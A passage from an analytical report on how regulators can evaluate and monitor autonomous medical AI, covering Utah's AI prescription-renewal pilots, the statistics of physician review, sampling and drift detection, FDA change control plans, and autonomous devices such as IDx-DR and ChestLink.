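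One physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes in which the language model judge had found different leading diagnoses, although the published match count implies there were only 95. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in 9, found that the diagnoses were the same in 36, and couldn't decide in 17. Counting those 36 pairs as matches would raise the diagnostic match rate to about 88 percent, so the judge was sometimes too strict. But the physician could recognise the AI's notes by their style after a few pairs. Nobody systematically reviewed the 405 matches, which would include any cases where the AI and the clinician made the same error.

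Even after that correction, the diagnoses differed or remained in doubt in about 60 encounters, while the treatment plans diverged in only four. This gap isn't necessarily a flaw, because the most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and a patient may get much the same advice whichever respiratory infection the clinician diagnoses. But it makes the 99.2 percent figure weak evidence of whether the AI can tell conditions apart when the treatment depends on the diagnosis.

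Hayat and colleagues called the study exploratory and did no power analysis. They found no hallucinations, meaning diagnoses or treatments that the conversation did not support, and put the upper limit on their frequency at 0.7 percent. That limit assumes the check missed none. It also covers only what the AI invented, whereas the main danger in a renewal is a fact the AI never learned.

The study supports the modest conclusion that the AI can interview patients with common urgent-care complaints and write plans that seldom conflict with a clinician's. This is a reasonable basis for a trial in which physicians review the AI's plans before they take effect.

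### When the physician is the one who is wrong

Disagreement counts against the AI in every Utah pilot, but the AI may be more accurate than the physician. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October, of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system started from a patient's first complaint and chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. The physicians could use reference materials.

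Suppose one of those physicians reviewed MAI-DxO on the emergency cases, and the physician's errors were independent of the AI's. In cases where only one of them was right, it would be the AI 82 percent of the time. That share would be higher if they tended to fail on the same hard cases. A regulator who treated every disagreement as the AI's mistake would be wrong in most of the cases where only one was right, and a company could raise its agreement rate by making the AI less accurate.

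An earlier study of real patients, described by Hayat and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It compared an AI made by K Health with clinicians at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. The AI and the clinicians agreed in only 56.8 percent of 461 virtual urgent-care visits, far below any of Utah's pass marks. Yet expert adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1 percent of visits and the clinicians' in 67.1 percent.

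Adding a physician also does not reliably improve on a strong AI. *AI Consilium* summarises two randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which physicians working with an AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. Human review can remove correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

The Microsoft study is limited by its use of simulated cases. epocrates makes a similar criticism of a recent argument for autonomous medical AI, whose data come almost entirely from written cases and simulated tasks. Two of its four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. Some studies do measure results in patients. In a 2023 randomised trial cited by Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. This result does not depend on assuming that the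 physicians were right.

For renewals, the bigger limitation is that better reasoning cannot make up for missing information. When a Doctronic reviewer asks for a potassium test, the AI may be better at pharmacology than the reviewer and still be wrong to renew, because the right decision depends on the test result.

Without such results, one agreement rate is compatible with very different systems:

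| Renewals that are inappropriate | Share of those that reviewers catch | Sound renewals that reviewers object to | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| 18% | 50% | 0% | 91% |
| 1% | 70% | 8.4% | 91% |

In the last row, only about one objection in 13 identifies a real mistake. The AI in that row is much safer than the one in the second row, but the published 91 percent is not enough to tell them apart.

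### Remedies for weak review

Each of the main remedies addresses a different weakness, so a pilot would need more than one.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded independent review | Influence of the AI's answer | Facts that the AI never collected |
| Planted test errors | Unknown reviewer sensitivity | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Outside adjudication | The company's interest in agreement | Errors in cases the adjudicators never receive |
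| Outcome follow-up | Unseen laboratory results and delayed harm | Harm too rare to appear in the sample |

*Blinded review* hides the AI's recommendation until the physician has recorded a decision. The physician can then see the recommendation and change the decision, so the patient still benefits from both opinions. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that physicians would catch more of the AI's errors under blinding but also raise many more false objections, so someone has to investigate the disagreements before counting them for or against the AI.

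*Planted errors* measure reviewer sensitivity, s, directly. The pilot adds invented cases with a known mistake to the review queue and counts how many the physicians catch. If they catch 14 of 20, the estimate is 70 percent, but the true figure could be as low as 49 percent (the one-sided 95 percent lower bound). If they catch 70 of 100, the lower bound rises to 62 percent. The physicians should know that planted cases exist, and the software must prevent any of them from reaching a pharmacy. The cases should include omissions, such as a patient whose blood test is two years old, as well as obvious drug interactions. Frequent planted errors would keep reviewers unusually alert, so measured sensitivity would probably be somewhat higher than sensitivity to real, rarer errors. Even so, this is the easiest way to estimate s.

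*Outside adjudication* has already begun in Utah, where volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's data. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a new network of third-party evaluators that will assess products. These reviewers need a random sample of the cases where company physicians agreed with the AI, as well as the cases they disputed. If they see only the disputed cases, they can remove false objections but will never find an error that both the AI and the first reviewer missed. If they re-read 100 randomly chosen agreed cases and find no harmful decision, the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions among all agreed cases is about 3 percent, assuming the outside reviewers miss nothing.

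*Outcome follow-up* reveals facts that none of the reviewers could see. For example, when patients share their health records under the state's proposed compromise, a physician could judge the renewal from the AI's conversation alone, then open the record and note whether it changes the decision. However, these patients may have more regular care than those who refuse to share, so the pilot would also need tests in a random sample.

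For lisinopril, the pilot could offer a free potassium test to randomly chosen patients whose renewals both the AI and the physician had approved. If high potassium were as common among them as in the drug's trials, at 2.2 percent, testing 135 patients would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. The pilot could also contact patients again at 90 days to ask about hospital visits and new symptoms. Without this follow-up, Doctronic may never learn that a patient was harmed. Its contract exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A hospital doctor who treats a patient two months after a renewal may therefore have no record of the AI's reasoning and no reason to tell Doctronic what happened.

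## Which cases are counted, and what sampling catches after release

Careful reviewers make each supervised case more informative, but it is still evidence mainly about similar drugs and patients. Physicians who check 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets learn little about how the AI handles blood thinners.

### How far 250 cases stretch over 190 drugs

With 250 cases, the 190 drugs still on Doctronic's list would average 1.3 cases each. Even if every request were equally likely to be for any of these drugs, about 51 of them would not come up at all, by chance alone.

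Some drugs are also far more popular than others. Suppose the second most requested drug gets half as many requests as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The ten most popular drugs would then account for half of the 250 cases, and roughly 100 drugs would have none. Under the original rule, the AI could have started renewing those 100 drugs autonomously on the same day as the popular ones.

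The newer rule requires 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group, but the Utah Office of AI Policy doesn't define a group in its FAQ. The nine classes in the contract's drug list are the obvious candidates:

| Class | Drugs | Cases per drug if 250 cases spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 5 | 50 |
| Men's health | 7 | 36 |
| Eyes | 8 | 31 |
| Metabolic | 12 | 21 |
| Women's health | 15 | 17 |
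| Mental and brain health | 21 | 12 |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | 8 |
| Cardiovascular | 41 | 6 |
| Inflammation and pain | 49 | 5 |

Fifty clean cases with one blood thinner would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions for that drug at 5.8 percent, while five with one painkiller would leave it at 45 percent. These bounds are too high where the drugs in a class share the same risks, as several of the glaucoma drops do, because a clean case with one drug is also some evidence about the others.

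The blood thinners are less alike. The class contains aspirin, clopidogrel, ticagrelor, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the AI could reach 250 cases almost entirely through aspirin. The Utah Office of AI Policy proposed in its May memorandum asking about bleeding before every refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and requiring a physician visit at around day 90. Aspirin renewals would not test those safeguards, so those three drugs need a separate count. Ticagrelor can also cause serious bleeding, but the proposal omits it.

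How long a class takes to reach 250 depends on the total volume of renewals and the class's share of them. In January, Fortune reported co-founder Adam Oskowitz's estimate that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. The actual pace through September was about 67 completed renewals a month.

| Class's share of renewals | Time to 250 at 67 renewals a month | Time to 250 at 20,000 renewals a year |
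|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 37 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 5% | 6 years | 3 months |
| 2% | 16 years | 7 to 8 months |

A pilot can last three years at most, and at the current pace a class with less than about a tenth of all renewals would not reach the 250-renewal threshold in that time. Physicians would go on checking every case in that class, which is safe for patients but expensive, and gives the company a reason to ask for broader groups. If regulators merged the blood thinners into the cardiovascular class, 250 renewals of statins and blood pressure tablets could release apixaban, a blood thinner, from prior review. The state should therefore publish its definition of a group before any group reaches 250.

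### Why the first cases are easier

People who sign up early for an AI service may differ from those who sign up later. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that patients have to start the request themselves, go online and photograph an old label, which may exclude people who use little technology. An 85-year-old with eight prescriptions and no smartphone is unlikely to be among the first 250 patients, but she may well join in the second year, when her daughter or her clinic sets up the account.

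A shift toward more complex patients can raise the rate of harm without any change in the AI. Suppose the AI makes 0.2 harmful decisions per 1,000 renewals for simple patients and 5 per 1,000 for complex ones, such as people with kidney disease who take many medicines. If 5 percent of early users are complex, the overall rate is 0.44 per 1,000. If that share later rises to 30 percent, the rate becomes 1.64 per 1,000, nearly four times as high.

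Exclusions also make the counted cases easier. Legion's patients must be stable and have had no psychiatric hospitalisation in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. August AI may renew prescriptions only for stable adults, as Holland & Knight note. These limits are sensible and don't bias the evidence as long as they remain in force after release. But a clean record among stable patients would not justify extending the service to someone who left a psychiatric hospital last month.

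Escalation has a similar but less obvious effect. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's AI escalated cases for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work. The 72 percent of cases in which it recommended renewal were therefore the simpler ones. A good agreement rate on those cases depends on the AI continuing to escalate the rest.

If the company tunes the system to be less cautious, the AI will renew some of the harder cases it now escalates. Suppose the AI now recommends renewal in 720 of 1,000 cases, and 1 in 1,000 of those renewals is harmful. If it then renews a third of the 280 cases it now escalates, and 2 percent of those renewals are harmful, the overall rate of harmful renewals rises to about 3.2 in 1,000. The earlier supervised renewals would provide no evidence about the cases that caused the increase.

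The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer requests. Counting filled prescriptions could weaken that protection. If only the AI's own recommendations count, and physicians approve all of them, reaching 250 takes 347 requests at today's escalation rate and would take 308 after the tuning just described. Counting every completed request, including escalations, would remove that advantage.

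### Quotas for risky cases

A *stratified quota* sets a separate minimum for each type of case. Regulators could divide patients by kidney function, age and number of medicines as well as by drug. August AI's agreement partly does this. FOX 13 News reports that the agreement's list of about 148 drugs is sorted by risk and that the pilot starts with the lower-risk ones.

Quotas help most with uncommon patients. If 5 percent of requests come from complex patients, a run of 250 cases will include about 12 of them, and twelve clean cases leave an upper bound of 22 percent for that group. With a quota of 125 simple and 125 complex patients, the bound for each group would be 2.4 percent. That is worse for simple patients than the 1.3 percent from the unplanned mix, but reviewers would learn much more about the group most at risk.

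Filling that quota takes time, because the service would have to handle about 2,500 requests to see 125 complex patients. The regulator could lift prior review for simple patients earlier and keep it for complex ones. The company could also *oversample* complex patients by recruiting them through clinics, so that they make up a larger share of the study than of the service's usual patients.

An oversampled study needs weights before anyone can read an overall rate from it:

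overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of future patients × group's rate)

If reviewers find no harmful decisions among 125 simple patients and two among 125 complex ones, the raw rate is 0.8 percent. Weighted by the mix of patients after release, the rate is 0.08 percent if 5 percent are complex and 0.48 percent if 30 percent are. The safety of release therefore depends heavily on who uses the service afterwards, which the company can only estimate in advance.

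### When a change makes old evidence expire

Even a well-chosen set of cases is evidence about one version of the AI, used for certain drugs and patients. How much of it survives a change depends on what changed:

| Change | What the old cases still support | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying language model | Identity checks, pharmacy connection, physician handover | All clinical decisions and interviews |
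| Reworded instructions or questions | Parts of the interview that behave as before | Decisions that depend on the new wording |
| Added drug | Renewals of the existing drugs | The new drug and its interactions with the others |
| New patient group | Patients like the earlier ones | The new group, for every drug it uses |

Even a small change to a question's wording may affect how patients answer. If a developer shortens "Have you had your kidneys and potassium tested in the past year?" to "Are your tests up to date?", more patients may answer yes without knowing which tests the question means. The state's own safety proposals would also change the AI by adding questions about bleeding to the apixaban interview. Safety is a good reason to make that change, but earlier apixaban renewals would provide no evidence that the AI interprets the answers to the new questions correctly.

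The languages patients speak may also change. The Utah Office of AI Policy lists multilingual support among the benefits it has heard about anecdotally, but it postponed data on specific patient populations until later phases. A high agreement rate for interviews in English would be weak evidence about interviews in Spanish or Vietnamese, particularly if the reviewing physician reads only a translation.

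Replaying stored cases is an easy first check on an update. Doctronic must log every decision point, so it could run 600 old conversations through the old and new versions and send physicians any case in which the decisions differ. If none differ, the upper bound on the share of similar cases that the update would change is 0.5 percent. Replay can't show what would happen if the new version asked a different question, because the stored conversation contains no answer to it. An update therefore needs some live cases under prior review as well.

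Under the Doctronic contract, the AI may renew only drugs on the attached list, and the state must approve any addition because changes to the proposal require written approval from the Utah Office of AI Policy. But the contract has no clause that restarts the count of physician-overseen cases when the AI itself is updated. Neither the FAQ's list of amendments nor the office's summary of Legion's terms mentions such a clause.

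Doctronic's plans to expand make the gap more important. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, such as GLP-1 medicines for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. The founders also hope to start writing low-risk new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, according to Fortune. Starting an antibiotic requires a diagnosis, which a renewal doesn't, so the supervised renewals would provide very little evidence about how well the system makes that decision.

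### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some medical software, lets manufacturers seek authorisation for updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

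The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on such plans for AI. It recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo review for new types of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices. Brown and Szewczyk (*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025) note that the guidance also explains which labelling and quality obligations apply and when a change still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

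For a renewal AI, the plan might cover a switch to a newer language model. The company would commit to replaying 600 stored cases, running 299 scripted interviews with hard stops, and completing 250 live cases under prior review. It would set the pass marks before the new model exists. The impact assessment would name likely failures, such as the new model asking fewer follow-up questions, and explain how the company would return to the old version. Adding injectables could fall outside the plan and need a new application.

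The numbers in that example are not the FDA's, and how strict a plan is depends on the tests in it. But under a plan, unlike under the Utah contract, the company can't decide after an update how much testing the update needs. Utah could add a similar plan to its agreements without waiting for the FDA, since the agreements already specify safety protocols.

### What a 10 percent sample catches

Once the AI reaches sampling review, the statistics of rare harm become much less favourable. If 1 renewal in 1,000 is harmful and physicians review a random 10 percent, only 1 renewal in 10,000 is both harmful and reviewed. The chance that n renewals include at least one such case is

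1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.10)^n

This reaches 95 percent at about 30,000 renewals. By then the AI will have issued about 30 harmful ones.

| Review after release | Renewals before a 95 percent chance of catching at least one harmful decision | Harmful decisions issued by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, retrospectively | about 3,000 | 3 |
| Random 10 percent | about 30,000 | 30 |
| Random 5 percent | about 59,900 | 60 |
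| Random 10 percent, reviewers recognise half of harmful decisions | about 59,900 | 60 |

Reaching 30,000 renewals would take 18 months at 20,000 a year, but 37 years at Doctronic's pace through September. The 95 percent standard is demanding, but on average the first harmful decision would appear in the sample sooner, after 10,000 renewals. By then, about ten patients would have received a harmful renewal, including the one whose case the physician read.

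Random sampling is better at measuring common problems. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, physicians who review 100 of them can estimate an agreement rate of 91 percent to within about six percentage points. At 67 renewals a month, a 10 percent sample is only about seven cases, which is too few to estimate the rate with much precision. A small pilot should therefore review a fixed number of cases each month instead of a fixed share.

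### Watching for drift with a CUSUM chart

An AI's performance can also change when nobody has altered the software, a problem called *performance drift*. For example, a new guideline may shorten the interval between blood tests, pharmacies may begin recording doses differently, or the service may attract older patients. The AI keeps deciding as before, but more of its decisions are wrong.

A single monthly figure is a poor way to detect this because it varies so much by chance. A *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running total of excess errors, so that several slightly bad months add up to an alarm. It could work as follows for an AI that issues 1,000 renewals a month:

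1. Physicians review 100 randomly chosen renewals each month.
2. The supervised phase suggests that about 3 disagreements in 100 are normal, and the regulator wants to know quickly if the number rises to 6.
3. The regulator chooses an allowance between those numbers, here 4. Each month it subtracts 4 from the number of disagreements and adds the result to the running total.
4. If the total falls below zero, the regulator resets it to zero, so that a long good period can't hide a later decline.
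5. When the total reaches 6, the chart gives an alarm.

In symbols, S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + X(t) − 4), where X(t) is the number of disagreements in month t.

| Month | Disagreements in 100 reviews | Excess over 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | +1 | 6 (alarm) |

Month 7 looks ordinary by itself, and even the 7 disagreements in month 6 could be bad luck, but the last three months together are much harder to attribute to chance. If the true rate stays at 3 percent, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 12 years on average. If the rate doubles to 6 percent, the alarm comes after about 3.6 months, during which the AI issues about 3,600 renewals.

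A lower alarm limit would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms. Detection also takes longer when reviews accumulate slowly. At Doctronic's current pace, a 10 percent sample would need 15 months to collect 100 reviews, so the same chart would take about four and a half years to detect the doubling.

The chart can't do the same for harmful decisions because they are too rare. If 1 in 1,000 decisions is harmful, 100 reviews a month will include one about every ten months. If the rate doubled, they would include one about every five months. Disagreements are common enough to chart, but they reveal a rise in harm only if they rise with it.

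An alarm doesn't identify its cause. The AI may have become worse, the patients may have become more complex, or a stricter physician may have joined the reviewers. Separate charts for each medication group and each reviewer would help narrow down the cause. The company should also chart the escalation rate, which takes no physician time because the software records it for every request. With 1,000 requests a month, a fall from 28 to 24 percent would usually stand out within a month and could be the first sign that the AI has begun renewing prescriptions it used to escalate.

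Utah has not committed to this kind of monitoring for Doctronic. In its slides for the licensing board, the state listed assessment of model drift among its long-term ideas for regulation. The published results can't be used to detect drift, because they consist of percentages for the first five months and totals for the first nine. That would require monthly figures, broken down by drug group and software version.

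### Targeted sampling and outside reports

Reviewers can find more harm with the same amount of work if they focus on the cases where it is most likely. Suppose there are 1,000 renewals a month, one of them harmful, and a tenth of the renewals involve high-risk drugs or patients and account for 70 percent of the harm. A random sample of 100 renewals a month would include a harmful decision about once every ten months. If physicians instead reviewed 80 of the high-risk renewals and 20 of the others each month, they would see one roughly every two months. They would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one within about 5,300 renewals instead of 30,000, by which time about five harmful decisions would have occurred instead of 30.

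The gain depends on knowing which renewals are risky. If the software assigns risk from the patient's answers, the man with the salt substitute looks safe because he said his blood tests were up to date. Selecting by drug would avoid that mistake, since everyone on lisinopril would have a higher chance of review. The 20 cases from the other group are still needed because they can reveal risks nobody expected.

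Patients and pharmacists can report problems with any renewal, including those outside the sample. If they correctly reported one in ten harmful decisions, they would catch as many as perfect reviewers checking a 10 percent sample. If they reported one in five, the number of renewals needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one report would fall to about 15,000.

A pharmacist may notice that another doctor has prescribed an interacting drug. Patients may notice bleeding or dizziness but not connect it with a prescription renewed six weeks earlier. Before patients begin, Doctronic must tell them how to complain to the state, but complaints and pharmacists' referrals both depend on someone suspecting a problem.

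Renewal interviews are a more systematic source. The AI already asks about side effects and new medical events at each renewal, so the company could compare a patient's answers with those from the previous interview and have a physician review any reported hospital visit. However, a patient who suffered serious harm may never come back. The company would have to contact people who don't return, or its record would consist mostly of those who did well.

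### Returning to prior review

Monitoring protects later patients only if bad results change how the system is used. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's rule for Nolla and Expect Fitness, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event automatically and immediately pauses autonomous operation and returns every case to physician review. During sampling review, physicians must examine every reported adverse event and disagreement as well as the monthly sample.

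Doctronic's contract has no equivalent. In its April letter to the board, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing stressed the state's general power to modify or cancel the pilot. But officials would have to decide what to do after something had gone wrong, while the AI might still be issuing renewals. They could agree on the response beforehand:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Confirmed harmful decision | Prior review for that drug group until someone finds the cause |
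| CUSUM alarm in one group | Prior review for that group while outside physicians re-read the disagreements |
| Missed hard stop | Prior review for all groups, because they share the same interview |
| New underlying model | Prior review for all groups until the new version passes its own test |
| Overdue safety report or incomplete sample | Prior review for all groups until the data arrive |

A trigger that reacts to a single event will sometimes stop an AI that is performing as expected. If regulators accept 1 severe event in 10,000 renewals, an AI with that rate that issues 20,000 renewals a year will cause about two such events annually. The pause is still reasonable, since nobody knows at first whether the event is isolated, but the rule should also include conditions for resuming operation. If the investigation finds a fault in the software, the corrected version should start a new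 count. If it finds no fault and the rate is still within the accepted limit, the AI could resume after a shorter period of review.

The company also needs enough physicians to return to reviewing every renewal before release. At 20,000 renewals a year and five minutes each, that takes about 139 hours of physician time a month, while reviewing a 10 percent sample takes about 14. A company that has cut its reviewers to match the sample can't restore full review immediately, and stopping all renewals could leave people without heart tablets. The agreement should therefore require standby physicians, or a telehealth service that can take over the affected patients within a day or two.

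## Medical devices that already decide without a clinician

Utah's renewal pilots are recent, but regulators have let machines make some medical decisions alone for more than a decade. Four devices took different routes to that permission:

| Device | What it decides alone | Cases required | Supervised live phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether a person with diabetes needs an eye specialist | 149 people with the eye disease and 682 without it | None |
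| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | No stated number | Yes, at each hospital |
| DERM | That a suspicious skin lesion is benign | A number that each hospital agrees for itself | Advised at first, and throughout for people with black or brown skin |
| Sedasys | How much sedative a patient receives | A randomised trial of about 1,000 patients | Clinicians always stayed with the patient |

The first three devices leave every abnormal result to a clinician, so only all-clear results go unchecked. A false all-clear is their equivalent of a renewal that the AI should have escalated.

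### IDx-DR: a trial with a calculated size

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics test for this damage. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease or that the images are too poor to judge. No eye specialist reads the photographs. Patients who test positive go to a specialist, and the others should return later for another test.

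*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study that led to the device's authorisation. IDx, the developer, paid for the study, and the investigators designed it with advice from the FDA on the endpoints and statistics. In the first half of 2017, they enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The device had to meet thresholds for both *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

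For each measure, the investigators chose a rate that the trial had to rule out and a higher rate that they expected the device to reach. For sensitivity, these were 75 and 85 percent. They accepted a 2.5 percent chance of passing a device whose true sensitivity was only 75 percent, and wanted at least an 85 percent chance of passing one at 85 percent. The standard formula for this kind of test is

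n = ((1.96 × √(p0 × (1 − p0)) + z × √(p1 × (1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0))²

Here p0 is the rate to rule out, p1 is the expected rate, 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5 percent risk of a wrong pass, and z depends on the power. For sensitivity, p0 is 75 percent, p1 is 85 percent and z is 1.04 (85 percent power), so n is 149 people with the disease. For specificity, p0 is 77.5 percent, p1 is 82.5 percent and z is 1.28 (90 percent power), so n is 682 people without the disease. Both results match the trial's plan. Specificity needs far more people mainly because its two rates are half as far apart.

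The trial's protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, set a sample size of 845 people after exclusions. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with the disease. These patients made up 101 of the 198 people with disease in the final analysis. The statistician who started this recruitment did not know the AI's results, and the main analysis of specificity corrected for the change in recruitment.

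| Measure | Rate to rule out | Expected rate | People needed | People analysed | Result | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 149 | 198 | 87.4% | 81.1% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 682 | 621 | 89.5% | 86.5% |

Both lower limits are above the rates to rule out, so the device passed. Abràmoff and colleagues also say the sensitivity exceeded a target of 85 percent. The observed sensitivity did, but its lower limit was 81.1 percent, so the true sensitivity could be below 85 percent. The device could have passed the statistical test by finding about 161 of the 198 people with disease, or 81 percent.

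The *reference standard*, the measurement that counts as the truth, was independent of the AI and the photographs it used. Certified photographers took new images with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and also scanned the retina's thickness. Three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the AI's results. A separate company locked the software and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final. The reference grading was incomplete for 40 people. Even if the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

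This independence made the test harder. An almost identical version had reached 97 percent sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts judged the same images as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the better reference images, which revealed disease that ordinary photographs could not show. Of 19 people whose thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, the human readers identified the swelling in 6 from photographs, while the AI flagged 16 for referral. Reviewers in Utah see only the AI's file, so they, like the laboratory experts, judge the same information as the software.

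IDx-DR had no supervised live phase. Clinic staff did not see the AI's results during the trial, so for patients it worked like a silent trial. The FDA authorised the device on 11 April 2018, three months after IDx applied. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, lists the conditions for this type of device, including operator training and a protocol specifying which software changes need a new application. The manufacturer must also justify treating several samples from one patient as independent, which would affect any pilot that counts requests instead of patients.

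To test a later version, the company ran the new software on data from 850 of the original trial's participants, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Stored cases work better here than they do for renewals, because a retinal photograph doesn't change when the software does. But when the company paired its AI with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye, it ran another prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

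The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, and it accepts contractual liability for the results, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people who received an all-clear, or about 1 in 23, had more than mild disease. That rate of harmful decisions would be far too high to defend in a renewal pilot, but the consequences differ here because most of the missed disease was at an early stage, the next test may find it, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination.

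Trials of this kind are now usual for such devices. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a competing system, AEYE-DS, in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

### ChestLink: past images, then supervised reports

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports all other images. ChestLink's class IIb CE mark permits its sale in Europe for this autonomous use.

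Oxipit's route to autonomy resembles Utah's. Its *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes three stages at each hospital. The software first analyses the hospital's past X-rays to show how many it could report alone. It then writes preliminary reports on new X-rays, which staff from the hospital and Oxipit monitor. After that, it reports normal X-rays without review. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* says the first two stages should be complete before autonomous reporting starts. Neither description sets a number of cases or a pass mark, and the hospital and the company decide when the software is ready.

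AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that, before certification, the software processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with no clinically relevant errors. That would be very strong evidence if someone had checked every image thoroughly, but later studies make it more likely that the checks missed some errors or that the company defined a relevant error narrowly.

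| Study | X-rays | Called normal by ChestLink | Missed findings among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Oulu, Finland | 9,579 | 1,701 | 9 potentially significant (0.5%), none critical |
| Four hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 130 | 10 with any abnormality (7.7%), one of them critical |
| Inpatients and outpatients, Birmingham, England | 82,761 | about 9,800 | 15 clinically significant (0.15%) |

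The Birmingham figures come from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. At that rate, 500,000 X-rays would contain about 90 clinically significant misses.

The percentages vary so much partly because the studies counted different things. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022), a Finnish study, began with 156 X-rays that the AI had called normal and the original radiologist had not. Two radiologists re-read them and judged 147 of the disputed findings insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable, which lowered the miss rate from 9 percent to 0.5 percent. Many of the findings were minor, such as healed rib fractures. But the radiologists also counted findings as insignificant if they were visible only from the side, because the software analysed only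 frontal images at the time. Patients with those findings would still have received a normal report.

Keski-Filppula and colleagues, one of whom worked for Oxipit, conclude that the software would effectively not compromise patient safety, but their data don't establish this. They found no critical misses among 1,701 normal reports, which puts the upper bound on the rate of critical misses at about 1 in 570. For the X-rays that the AI and the radiologist both called normal, the researchers re-read the written reports but not the images, so they would not have found an abnormality that both had missed.

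The Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), used a stronger reference standard, in which three specialist chest radiologists classified each image. By that standard, ChestLink missed 1 of 617 critical X-rays, while the hospitals' original reports missed 39 of 597. A hospital that tested ChestLink only against its own reports would have counted some of its radiologists' errors as the software's.

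The patients also differed. In Denmark, 72 percent had an abnormal X-ray, so 10 of the 130 images the software labeled normal were actually abnormal, despite a sensitivity of 99.1 percent. With the same sensitivity, a much smaller share of normal labels would be wrong in a clinic where most people are healthy. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's error rate will apply to it, which is a good reason for Oxipit to begin with local images.

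The Swedish company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April and now owns ChestLink. US hospitals may have to wait for it. In November, Sectra announced products that included autonomous chest X-ray analysis and said FDA clearance was "being planned for selected applications", which it did not name.

### DERM: second reading until there is local confidence

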